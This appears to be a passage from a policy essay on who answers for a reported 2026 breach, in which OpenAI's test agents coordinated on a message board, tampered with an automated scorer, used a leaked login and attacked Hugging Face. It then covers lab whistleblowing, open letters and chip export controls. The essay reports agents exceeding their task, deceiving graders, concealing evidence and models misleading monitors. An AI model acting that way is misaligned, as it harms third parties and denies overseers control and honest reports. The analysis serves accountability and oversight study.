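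The accounts also give different impressions of how deceptive the agents were. The UN panel wrote that they went to "extreme lengths to conceal the evidence" of cheating, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. METR found small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Whenever METR saw agents give a reason for tampering, the reason was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that can fool a scorer may also be able to fool a person.

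OpenAI stresses that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the immediate lesson is that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. OpenAI's own report partly supports this, since the agents built their first message board without exploiting any flaw, using a login that OpenAI had given to all of them. The press release describes training as the more serious concern, because current methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals and knowingly break safety instructions.

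### What each contributor knew and controlled

| Contributor | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation designers | Results showed that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, though it is unclear whether anyone had looked | Which exercises to run, for how long and with which safeguards |
| Engineers | One team had seen the message board and the internet access in late May | What the model's training rewarded, and whom to tell about what they saw |
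| On-call responders | By 27 June, that agents in a test were communicating and moving around the network | Whether to recommend stopping the test |
| Managers of the July response | That agents had taken over a service, but not that they were working together | The repairs and, presumably, the decision to resume |
| Executives | Unclear before 20 July | Budgets, priorities and how widely to monitor |
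| The agents | Many wrote that the attack was outside their task | Their own next steps, within limits set by their training |

The impossible exercises mattered a lot. If we count the 198 exercises that OpenAI's models had never solved as impossible, they made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers included unsolvable exercises by accident. But OpenAI chose to give them to a model it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and to let it keep trying for a very long time. Each of these choices is defensible, but the combination was dangerous.

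Several outsiders also contributed to the breach. The software company JFrog made the internal service that the agents took over and had not found the flaws they used. Some Hugging Face users had left their passwords where anyone could read them, and Hugging Face's systems had weaknesses. None of them had reason to expect a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines will cause some harms for which nobody is responsible. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it. The maker of a learning machine does not specify everything it will do, and it may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Nobody is responsible for the resulting harm if the machine can't be responsible either.

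This argument fits the events of May better than the attack in July. On 12 May an agent that couldn't find a file left a note asking whether other agents had it, and hardly anyone would have predicted that the note would grow into a message board. By 7 July, however, staff had seen agents get onto the internet and take over a service. They could not have known that Hugging Face would be the victim, but they knew agents could do this kind of harm, and that is enough to make them responsible.

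The remaining excuses have more to do with OpenAI's organisation than with AI. The managers who made the decision in July did not know about the message board, though others had known about it in May and June. This is the problem of many hands, which could also arise at a chemical plant. The managers' ignorance excuses them only if they could not reasonably have avoided it.

OpenAI has supplied evidence that it could have detected the problem before the breach. It now has an automated system that reads agents' written reasoning during training and testing, and says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It had previously used such monitoring mainly on the agents that write code for its own staff. This evidence does not prove negligence, because wider monitoring takes computing power and OpenAI did not know in the spring what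 it knows now. But people decided which agents to monitor, and the unpredictability of AI does not excuse that decision.

Maximilian Kiener takes the opposite view to Matthias in *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance* (2024). He argues that many people are responsible when AI causes harm, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many of them in practice. The breach supports both claims. The table above lists five kinds of human contributor inside OpenAI alone, and each can truthfully say that others contributed too. If they all blame each other, Hugging Face might see little difference between this and a responsibility gap.

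Many people share responsibility for the breach, so they need to be ranked, and the obvious criteria are knowledge and control. By those criteria, the Hugging Face users with exposed passwords rank near the bottom. The on-call staff of 27 June rank higher, because they knew about the message board and could have recommended stopping the test. How much blame they deserve depends on how many similar alerts they handled in a normal week and what instructions they had. The managers and executives who decided how warnings moved through the company probably rank higher still, since a better system would have reduced the harm from the staff's mistake.

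### Whether blaming OpenAI closes the gap

Blaming OpenAI as a whole is simpler than ranking its employees by responsibility. But in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Isaac Taylor doubts that collective responsibility fills the responsibility gap that AI creates. One reason is that groups must also meet the conditions for responsibility, and may fail them for the same reasons as their members. If no employee could have foreseen some behaviour, it is hard to see how the company could have.

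OpenAI, however, meets the conditions that Christian List set for companies. He requires a group to have relevant information or be able to get it with reasonable effort. In one sense OpenAI did not know about the message board when it resumed testing, because nobody deciding on its behalf knew. But it only had to ask its own staff, and it could have left the tests off until someone had asked. The company therefore deserves blame even if each employee has a partial excuse, much as the owners of the Herald of Free Enterprise may have deserved blame.

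Taylor's doubt is more convincing in two other cases. OpenAI, JFrog, the designers of ExploitGym and Hugging Face never made a decision together, so blaming them as a group would add nothing to blaming each for its part. If the agents had attacked Hugging Face on 12 May, with no earlier warning, OpenAI might have been no more to blame than its engineers. OpenAI could still have owed compensation, because the law sometimes makes people who run dangerous activities pay for the damage whether or not they were careless.

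### Whether the agents themselves are to blame

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List tentatively argues that AI systems might also qualify as responsible agents if, like a responsible company, they can judge right from wrong and act on that judgement.

In the transcripts that METR read, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and they joined because they expected it to help the other agents. This contrasts with an earlier report in July by Fortune (2026) that the agents may not have considered their work cheating. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent called the use of a leaked login "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, and then continued: "Yet goal solution." Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours joined the attack quickly. At least one agent judged another's activity to be malicious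 and decided not to take part, according to a passage of METR's report that a reader quoted on LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

A person who knows that something is wrong and does it anyway is guilty, so the agents' behaviour does not by itself show that they lacked moral agency. But their written reasoning is weaker evidence than a confession, because a model trained on human writing can produce moral remarks that have little influence on what it does next. One agent's refusal suggests that such reasoning sometimes affects behaviour, but the other agents' conduct suggests that its influence was usually too weak. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded a growing amount of sophisticated cheating.

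It is also unclear whether to blame a single agent, the model or the swarm. Each agent was one run of the model and ended within days. The model made no decisions outside those runs. The swarm had some rules, such as words for telling others to wait or stop, but the agents often ignored each other and got in each other's way. In Stephanie Collins's terms, the swarm looks more like a coalition than a collective, because it had a shared aim but no reliable way to decide as a group. OpenAI has locked away the model and stopped training it, which prevents a repeat but hardly punishes anyone.

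List's practical proposal doesn't depend on settling this. He would have regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their designers had made them function as moral agents or if somebody had accepted liability for them. OpenAI's agents fail the first condition because they mostly did not act on the judgements they expressed. Under the second, OpenAI would have accepted liability before the tests began for whatever the agents did, and Hugging Face would not have needed to prove which employee was careless.

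Blaming agents can also distract people from their makers. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures more important issues. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the panel's preliminary report in July, though it praises a line in the report that traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The complaint is a fair warning about language, but the agents' motives still matter to anyone trying to prevent another attack, and an investigator can describe them without excusing OpenAI.

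### Explaining is only part of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens argues that an actor is accountable to a forum only if the forum can question and judge the actor's explanation. Consequences need not follow every time, but if none are possible, the actor is only giving information.

OpenAI has disclosed a lot about the breach. Its technical report runs to 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and includes embarrassing details such as the advice of 27 June. But the public, to whom the report is addressed, cannot cross-examine OpenAI about it.

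Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts and the messages from the board. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material. OpenAI decided which dates they would examine and agreed a list of seven questions with them. The list left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and how well OpenAI had responded. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that such a review is not a search for root causes. The review could reveal a great deal about the agents, but not which people at OpenAI had failed.

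OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except in places marked in the text. METR stands by its findings, but admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future influenced some of its judgement calls about drafting. The admission makes METR more believable, but it also shows the limits of an investigation that depends on the goodwill of the company being investigated.

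The UN panel judged OpenAI more freely. In its brief, it found failures in how OpenAI isolated its network, handled logins, monitored the agents and responded to warnings. But the panel has no power to question OpenAI or impose anything on it, and it offered decision-makers options rather than recommendations.

### Seven ways to hold OpenAI to account

Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane's *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005) distinguishes seven mechanisms for holding powerful organisations to account.

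| Mechanism | How it works |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors discipline or remove their subordinates |
| Supervisory | One organisation oversees another |
| Fiscal | Funders demand reports and can withhold money |
| Legal | Courts and similar bodies apply the law |
| Market | Customers and investors can go elsewhere |
| Peer | Similar organisations judge each other |
| Public reputational | Bad publicity damages the organisation's standing |

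The hierarchical mechanism produced the most detailed changes. OpenAI says that staff who receive a severe alert can now end the experiment, and it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It is also defining who may decide to pause, contain and restart a system after an incident. These rules would have helped on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody thought they needed to stop it. OpenAI's plan changes procedures rather than punishing anyone. That may be wise for on-call staff, since an employee who fears punishment for misjudging an alert has a reason to keep quiet about the next one, but this is a weaker reason for sparing executives.

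OpenAI says its repairs went through its established safety reviews, in which the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee provides board-level oversight. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

Government has asked more independent questions. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists questions from Congress among the first responses, and in September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. A Senate inquiry can make a company explain itself in public but cannot fine the company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can take companies to court. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters at the end of September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported, however, that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach,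 so the breach can't have been the original cause, though it may have given the FTC more to ask about. The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

California's November lawsuit, which cites the breach, comes closest to a legal sanction. A court could penalise OpenAI or order it to change its conduct, but the suit has only begun. None of the public inquiries is known to have ended in a penalty, and Hugging Face, the obvious party to claim damages, is not known to have sued. Some laws now require laboratories to report incidents, but a duty to report incidents is not a sanction for causing them.

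Financial pressure on OpenAI has had little visible effect. The fiscal mechanism works best on organisations that depend on grants, as OpenAI once did, and no funder is known to have withheld money over the breach. Customers can punish a company that disappoints them by leaving, but the breach harmed another company and the agents had not touched the data of OpenAI's customers, so they had little selfish reason to leave. OpenAI lost some time by pausing training after the breach, but it chose to do so.

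Other laboratories responded by examining themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. One company's admission had usefully led another to look for the same fault. But the findings also left Anthropic badly placed to condemn OpenAI, since companies that share a failing may be reluctant to punish it even when they are good at recognising it.

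Publicity seems to have encouraged further openness. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that in September OpenAI announced a system for disclosing such incidents and disclosed six more cases. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that on 18 November the company disclosed another, in which an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI chose to publish these cases, and critics can use each one against it. If openness leads only to embarrassment, laboratories that disclose less will look safer.

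### Separating explanation from punishment

OpenAI has therefore explained a good deal, but so far others have imposed few consequences on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this kind of explanation "answerability" and reserve "accountability" for cases where the explanation can lead to something, such as a correction, compensation or, where deserved, a penalty. By that definition, OpenAI's new procedures are some accountability, because they resulted from the investigation. But the company decided for itself what to correct, and it has not named anyone who answers for the decisions of June and July.

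More punishment would not necessarily help. A laboratory that expects a fine for every incident it reveals may stop looking for incidents, and METR's worry about discouraging invitations is a milder version of the same problem. Aviation deals with this by separating investigation from punishment. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand evidence after a plane crash but does not punish anyone, and parties suing for damages cannot use its reports as evidence. Courts and regulators establish fault separately.

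The reader who discussed METR's report on LessWrong wanted AI companies to give neutral investigators the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, and wanted the law to require this if companies would not do it voluntarily. Such an investigator could have asked OpenAI about matters that METR's terms did not cover, including why the staff on call on 27 June thought the test could continue and who allowed it to resume on 7 July.

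## Laboratory employees: from Project Maven to Pacing the Frontier

Laboratory employees often learn of a company's mistakes long before investigators do. No laboratory can yet train a frontier model without its employees, few people have the necessary skills, and rivals will hire most of those who leave, so a threat to resign is serious. Employees are also more believable than most critics because they know the technology and often lose money if the company's value falls.

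Laboratory employees don't always use their power in favour of caution. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used it to bring back the chief executive the directors had dismissed. In the five episodes below, employees used it to restrain a company or warn the public.

| Episode | Demand | People | Cost to the company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven protest, 2018 | Google should end a Pentagon contract | Over 4,000 signatories and about a dozen resignations | One contract and the prospect of more | Google did not renew it |
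| "Right to Warn", 2024 | Freedom to report risks | 13 signatories | Less control over what staff reveal | California later passed a narrower version |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | American support for tools to slow AI research | 1,134 signatories at launch, 1,386 later | Almost none | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Researchers should insist on different conditions | One | One researcher and bad publicity | A senior colleague agreed in public |
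| Axios report, 24 November 2026 | None in common, though some wanted training to stop | More than two dozen sources | Bad publicity | Calls in Congress to hear from staff |

### What the protests achieved

Project Maven was a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google employees who protested against it asked their chief executive to give up a specific contract, which he could do without anyone else's agreement. The contract was initially worth only about $9 million, according to press reports, although internal emails anticipated far more. Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. But other contractors, notably Palantir, continued the project, and Google withdrew that pledge in 2025. The employees changed what Google did for several years but did not stop the Pentagon from getting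 the technology.

Later protesters at Google were less successful. In 2024 employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government that Google shared with Amazon. Google kept the contract and fired about 50 people. Much more money was at stake, and a company can more easily justify firing people for occupying an office than for signing a letter.

Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Yet he told Mills (2026, *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He objected to the race itself. He therefore gave good evidence of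 what his colleagues feared, but none of specific misconduct.

Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% but added that current models pose no such threat. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* wrongly gives his figure as under 10%. Hubinger's reply made it harder to dismiss Coxon's account of his colleagues' beliefs as one unhappy employee's impression.

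Sources for Axios's November report said that some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had hidden their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that some employees also feared executives would put profit first and had become "out of touch" with the danger. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that others thought researchers could still fix the problems. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Inc. Russia points out that outsiders can't judge how serious the danger is while the models remain closed. Someone with access therefore has to investigate the anonymous employees' claims.

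### What the July letter asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, asked nothing of the signatories' employers, and proposed no date or danger level at which anyone should use the tools. Washington could grant the whole request by funding research on verification while every laboratory continued at full speed.

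Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this restraint a strength, because people who think a slowdown is premature could still sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, replied that the letter was "softpedaling". He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. Both seem right, because the vague wording attracted more signatures but made them weaker evidence of support for a slowdown.

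The 70 public comments collected in a copy of *Pacing the Frontier* confirm how much the signatories disagreed.

- *Whether the pace is dangerous.* Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think it was yet. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future.
- *How far to go.* Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he feared that a careless attempt at pacing would do more harm than good.
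- *Who should act.* Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped that laboratories would start designing mechanisms before the government got involved. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI worried about both regulatory capture and governments' use of the technology.
- *The United States' position.* Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted it to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google wanted it to work with China.

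Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down should mean moving effort into safety research, without reducing the pace of research and development. Some of the 1,386 people explicitly rejected a pause, so it would be wrong to cite them all as supporters of one.

### When the executives sign too

Many laboratory leaders signed the July 2026 letter, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, whereas the Maven protesters had addressed their letter to their boss. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the 2026 letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter was therefore closer to joint lobbying by an industry and its staff than to a protest. This may explain why it contains no demand that would require a laboratory to give anything up.

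Executives' support still made signing safer for junior staff, though 267 of the first 1,134 signatories remained anonymous. It also showed Washington that the industry would not unite against a request for these tools.

Most importantly, the letter gave employees something to hold their leaders to. A signatory at Anthropic can ask whether the company's lobbyists are working for the tools Amodei requested, and a signatory at OpenAI can ask whether its lobbyists are working for what Pachocki signed for. Employees can ask this without resigning or revealing a secret, and the answers would be a better test of the executives' sincerity than the letter.

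### Why employees stay quiet

Pay is an obvious obstacle. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he could say he had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised. Most of his colleagues had much more to lose. Anthropic seems aware that money can distort judgement. According to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026), job candidates say they were asked how they would feel if the company's stock became worthless. One candidate admitted that this would be unwelcome and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. A hypothetical question cannot reveal much about how someone will behave years later with a fortune at stake. Anthropic's stock-market listing may help in one respect, since employees who can sell their shares can better afford to leave.

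Confidentiality agreements stop people from explaining what worries them. In its 2024 exit papers, OpenAI threatened to take away shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press reported them.

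A few weeks later, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published "Right to Warn". It said that while government oversight of the companies was lacking, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", The Hill reported. "Right to Warn" asked the companies to give up agreements against criticism, accept anonymous reports and promise not to retaliate. It also asked for protection for people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

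Employees can also lose their jobs for speaking up inside the company, or fear that they will. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for what it called a leak. He said managers had told him that a major reason was a memo he sent to the board about poor security. OpenAI denied this. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but colleagues who believed him had a reason not to raise their own concerns.

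Even someone willing to accept all of this may achieve little, because others will take over the work. People who leave also often do the same work elsewhere. Jan Leike, William Saunders and Todor Markov all left OpenAI in 2024, criticised it publicly, and signed the July 2026 letter as employees of Anthropic. They may well have chosen the more careful company, but their departures moved their skills from one frontier laboratory to another.

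### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to silence or punish employees for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague who can investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

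The protection has three large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes contractors and most engineers. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The act doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press or the public.

If an OpenAI engineer had gone to the attorney general in late May about the agents' message board, SB 53 could have protected her only if her job included dealing with safety incidents. Even then, she would have struggled to argue that a message board threatened 50 lives, so she would have needed to show reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was breaking the act. Other Californian law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but reckless decisions are not always illegal. SB 53 would not have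 protected Coxon either, since he trained models and published his warning on social media.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would close some of these gaps. It would cover contractors and former staff, and protect reports that a company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. Employees could not sign these rights away. They could complain to the Labor Department and eventually go to a federal court, which could order reinstatement and double back pay. The bill would protect disclosures to regulators, Congress and managers, but still not to the press.

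Anthropic's listing also brought its staff under a federal law that protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, whatever their job. An employee who knew that Anthropic had lied to investors about its safeguards could use that law. It wouldn't help an employee whose company had described a danger honestly and then gone ahead. Anthropic might claim to have done this by listing "existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus.

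### Whether employees can act together

Employees of the frontier laboratories are not a group agent. In Stephanie Collins's terms they are a combination, though the signatories of the July letter may form a coalition around their one request. Nobody can negotiate or accept a company's offer on the signatories' behalf, and their comments suggest they would disagree about what to accept. A union or a staff council with a voting procedure could become a group agent. Until one exists, any duties belong to individual employees, and these include a duty to help organise.

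Laboratory employees can organise more easily than most people, but fear of acting alone still makes it difficult. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this problem simply in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). To adapt his model to a laboratory, suppose it has 100 employees, each of whom will stop work once a certain number of others have. One needs nobody else, another needs one, another two, and so on up to 99. The first to stop prompts the second, who prompts the third, until all 100 have stopped. Now suppose the employee who needed one colleague needs two instead. The first person stops and nobody follows, although opinion in the company has hardly changed.

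The lack of a visible wave of resignations after one like Coxon's is therefore weak evidence about how many colleagues share his fears. Public statements can reveal where people stand. In early 2026, Google and OpenAI employees who opposed military uses of AI said that the government was trying to divide their companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as saying that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". However, employees who sign a letter that their chief executive has also signed reveal little about what they would risk.

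A conditional pledge would be more useful. Each employee could promise to stop a certain kind of work if, say, 500 others made the same promise, and a trusted outsider could keep the names secret until enough people had joined. The pledge would need a precise trigger, such as training a new model before embedded evaluators had finished their review. It would be harder to agree on than the July letter, and those who joined would risk dismissal. But it would let worried employees make a credible threat to withhold their labour, which they have every right to do. They have much less right to decide the pace of AI for everyone else, which is a good reason to demand independent review rather than a particular speed.

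### Staying or leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in a declining organisation can either leave or stay and complain. Managers listen more carefully to people who might leave, but they hear fewer complaints once the most worried members have all left.

Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Leaving let Coxon speak more freely, and giving up his shares made him more believable. In the version of his thread translated by Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he also used his departure to ask researchers still at the laboratories whether they should shrug and say it was happening anyway or use the moment to demand different conditions. By staying, Hubinger kept his access to Anthropic's models and his chance to make them safer. His support for Coxon's warning also carried the authority of a current employee.

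Staying is easier to justify for someone whose work directly reduces the danger than for someone whose work mainly makes models more capable. But many employees will say they stay because a replacement would be less careful. Like a laboratory that makes this excuse, they then have to be more careful than the replacement would be, including when this annoys their managers. Hirschman noted that officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the American government became predictable dissenters, whom their colleagues could tolerate and ignore. An employee can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her resign and telling her manager, since the threat can only influence people who know about it.

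Neither staying nor leaving is always better. A pretraining researcher who has no influence over safety decisions and has stopped objecting probably does more good by leaving, provided he doesn't take the same job at a rival. A member of a small safety team may do more good by staying, as long as the company still acts on what the team finds.

### Whether automation weakens their leverage

A laboratory that can automate its research may need fewer employees and have less reason to fear losing them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Two of its employees had described the change in comments on the July letter. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining, wrote that models did more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. Alex Cloud said he no longer wrote code himself and gave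 Claude high-level instructions instead.

However, the 26% figure is a poor measure of lost bargaining power. It covers only Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. More importantly, someone's share of the work may differ greatly from the damage they could do by stopping. A harbour pilot does a tiny part of the work of a voyage, but a large ship may be unable to enter port without one. If Claude cannot yet choose research directions or recognise when a large training run is going wrong, the people who do may become more valuable as the rest of the work speeds up.

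This advantage might not last. If models took over those tasks too, a company could continue with a few loyal managers and pay them enormous sums. Fewer people would also be able to notice trouble. Some of OpenAI's staff saw its agents using a message board in May because they were still looking at what the agents did. If agents ran most experiments and other agents monitored them, there might be no employee who knew enough to warn anyone.

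Automation could thus plausibly weaken employees' leverage, though the 26% figure does not show that they have already lost much of it. Employees who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to bargain soon for protections that would remain after it is gone, such as a staff representative on the board's safety committee or a guaranteed right to speak privately to embedded evaluators.

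## Chip makers, cloud companies and investors

A laboratory will still need chips however much of its research it automates. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and only a few companies can make or house them. These suppliers, and the investors whose money pays them, could slow AI development sharply. But the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave infrastructure providers only middling scores for responsibility.

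### Where one company could cut off supply

Factories called fabs make AI chips by printing a designer's circuits onto silicon with lithography machines. The finished chips run in data centres. The market shares below are rough because analysts differ over what to count.

| Step | Main companies | If the largest one refused to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, of the Netherlands, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips | Fabs could keep using the machines they have but could hardly expand |
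| Fabrication | TSMC, of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips | The supply of new AI chips would almost stop, because Samsung and Intel could replace little of it for years |
| Design | Nvidia sells well over half of AI chips, ahead of Google, Amazon and AMD | Many laboratories would struggle, but Google could carry on |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have a little over 60% of the cloud market | A customer could lose its computing power within a day but could look for another provider |

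Only ASML and TSMC could withhold something that every frontier laboratory needs. Nvidia is less essential than its size suggests, since Google trains Gemini on chips it designs itself and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. But TSMC makes most of those chips too, so a laboratory that stops buying from Nvidia still depends on TSMC.

If ASML refused to sell its machines, it would take years to affect training, because fabs already have machines from earlier sales. ASML is also not free to sell to everyone, since the Dutch government has never let it send an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. A cloud company can affect training much faster, but only by its own customers.

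### Why governments can count chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why computing power is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of electricity. A seller can withhold chips much more easily than anyone can stop people from copying data, algorithms or a trained model. Anyone who knows which chips a data centre has can also calculate how much computing it can do.

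American export rules do this calculation in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

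Running at 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take about two years to do the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that outsiders think were used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. The threshold is therefore high enough for small experiments but too low for frontier training. A company could rent 700 chips in each of ten data centres, but the rule adds together the chips in centres that share work. Chips training one model must constantly exchange data, so ten unconnected centres would be a poor substitute for one large one, though they could still run many copies of a finished model.

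Counting chips could also help verify an agreement to slow down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments could rule out secret, dangerous development if they accounted for nearly all AI chips and verified that those chips were being used for other purposes. It concedes that developers might one day use a different kind of hardware.

### Where denial fails

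Denying a company chips becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. After two years at that rate, a company could use the same chips to train a model that used to need eight times as many. Companies with more chips benefit from the same discoveries, so denying a company chips can keep it behind them, but cannot permanently stop it from training a model with a dangerous ability.

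The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in October that Chinese companies got about 24% of their AI computing power by renting chips abroad, which was legal, and about 22% from smuggled chips, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. If these estimates are right, almost half of their AI computing power came through gaps in the controls.

Chips are easy to count only if inspectors are shown the right ones. The United States had eight export-control officers posted around the world in 2025 and expects to have 20 by the end of 2026. In December 2025, one of them visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on Nvidia-powered servers. According to an indictment, he was looking at dummies with stickers peeled from the real servers, and the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. The case is ongoing.

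### What Washington allows

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has changed the rules several times. By December 2026 they worked like this:

- *The best chips.* Nvidia may not sell its Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.
- *Older chips.* The Commerce Department considers applications to sell the H200, which was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best in January, and AMD's similar MI325X. Sales to China may not exceed half of sales to American customers, independent laboratories in the United States must test the chips, and the chips are subject to a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.
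- *Chinese companies abroad.* Sellers also need a licence to supply a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries, as the Commerce Department confirmed in May, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026).
- *Rented chips.* Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies had 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show online shoppers.

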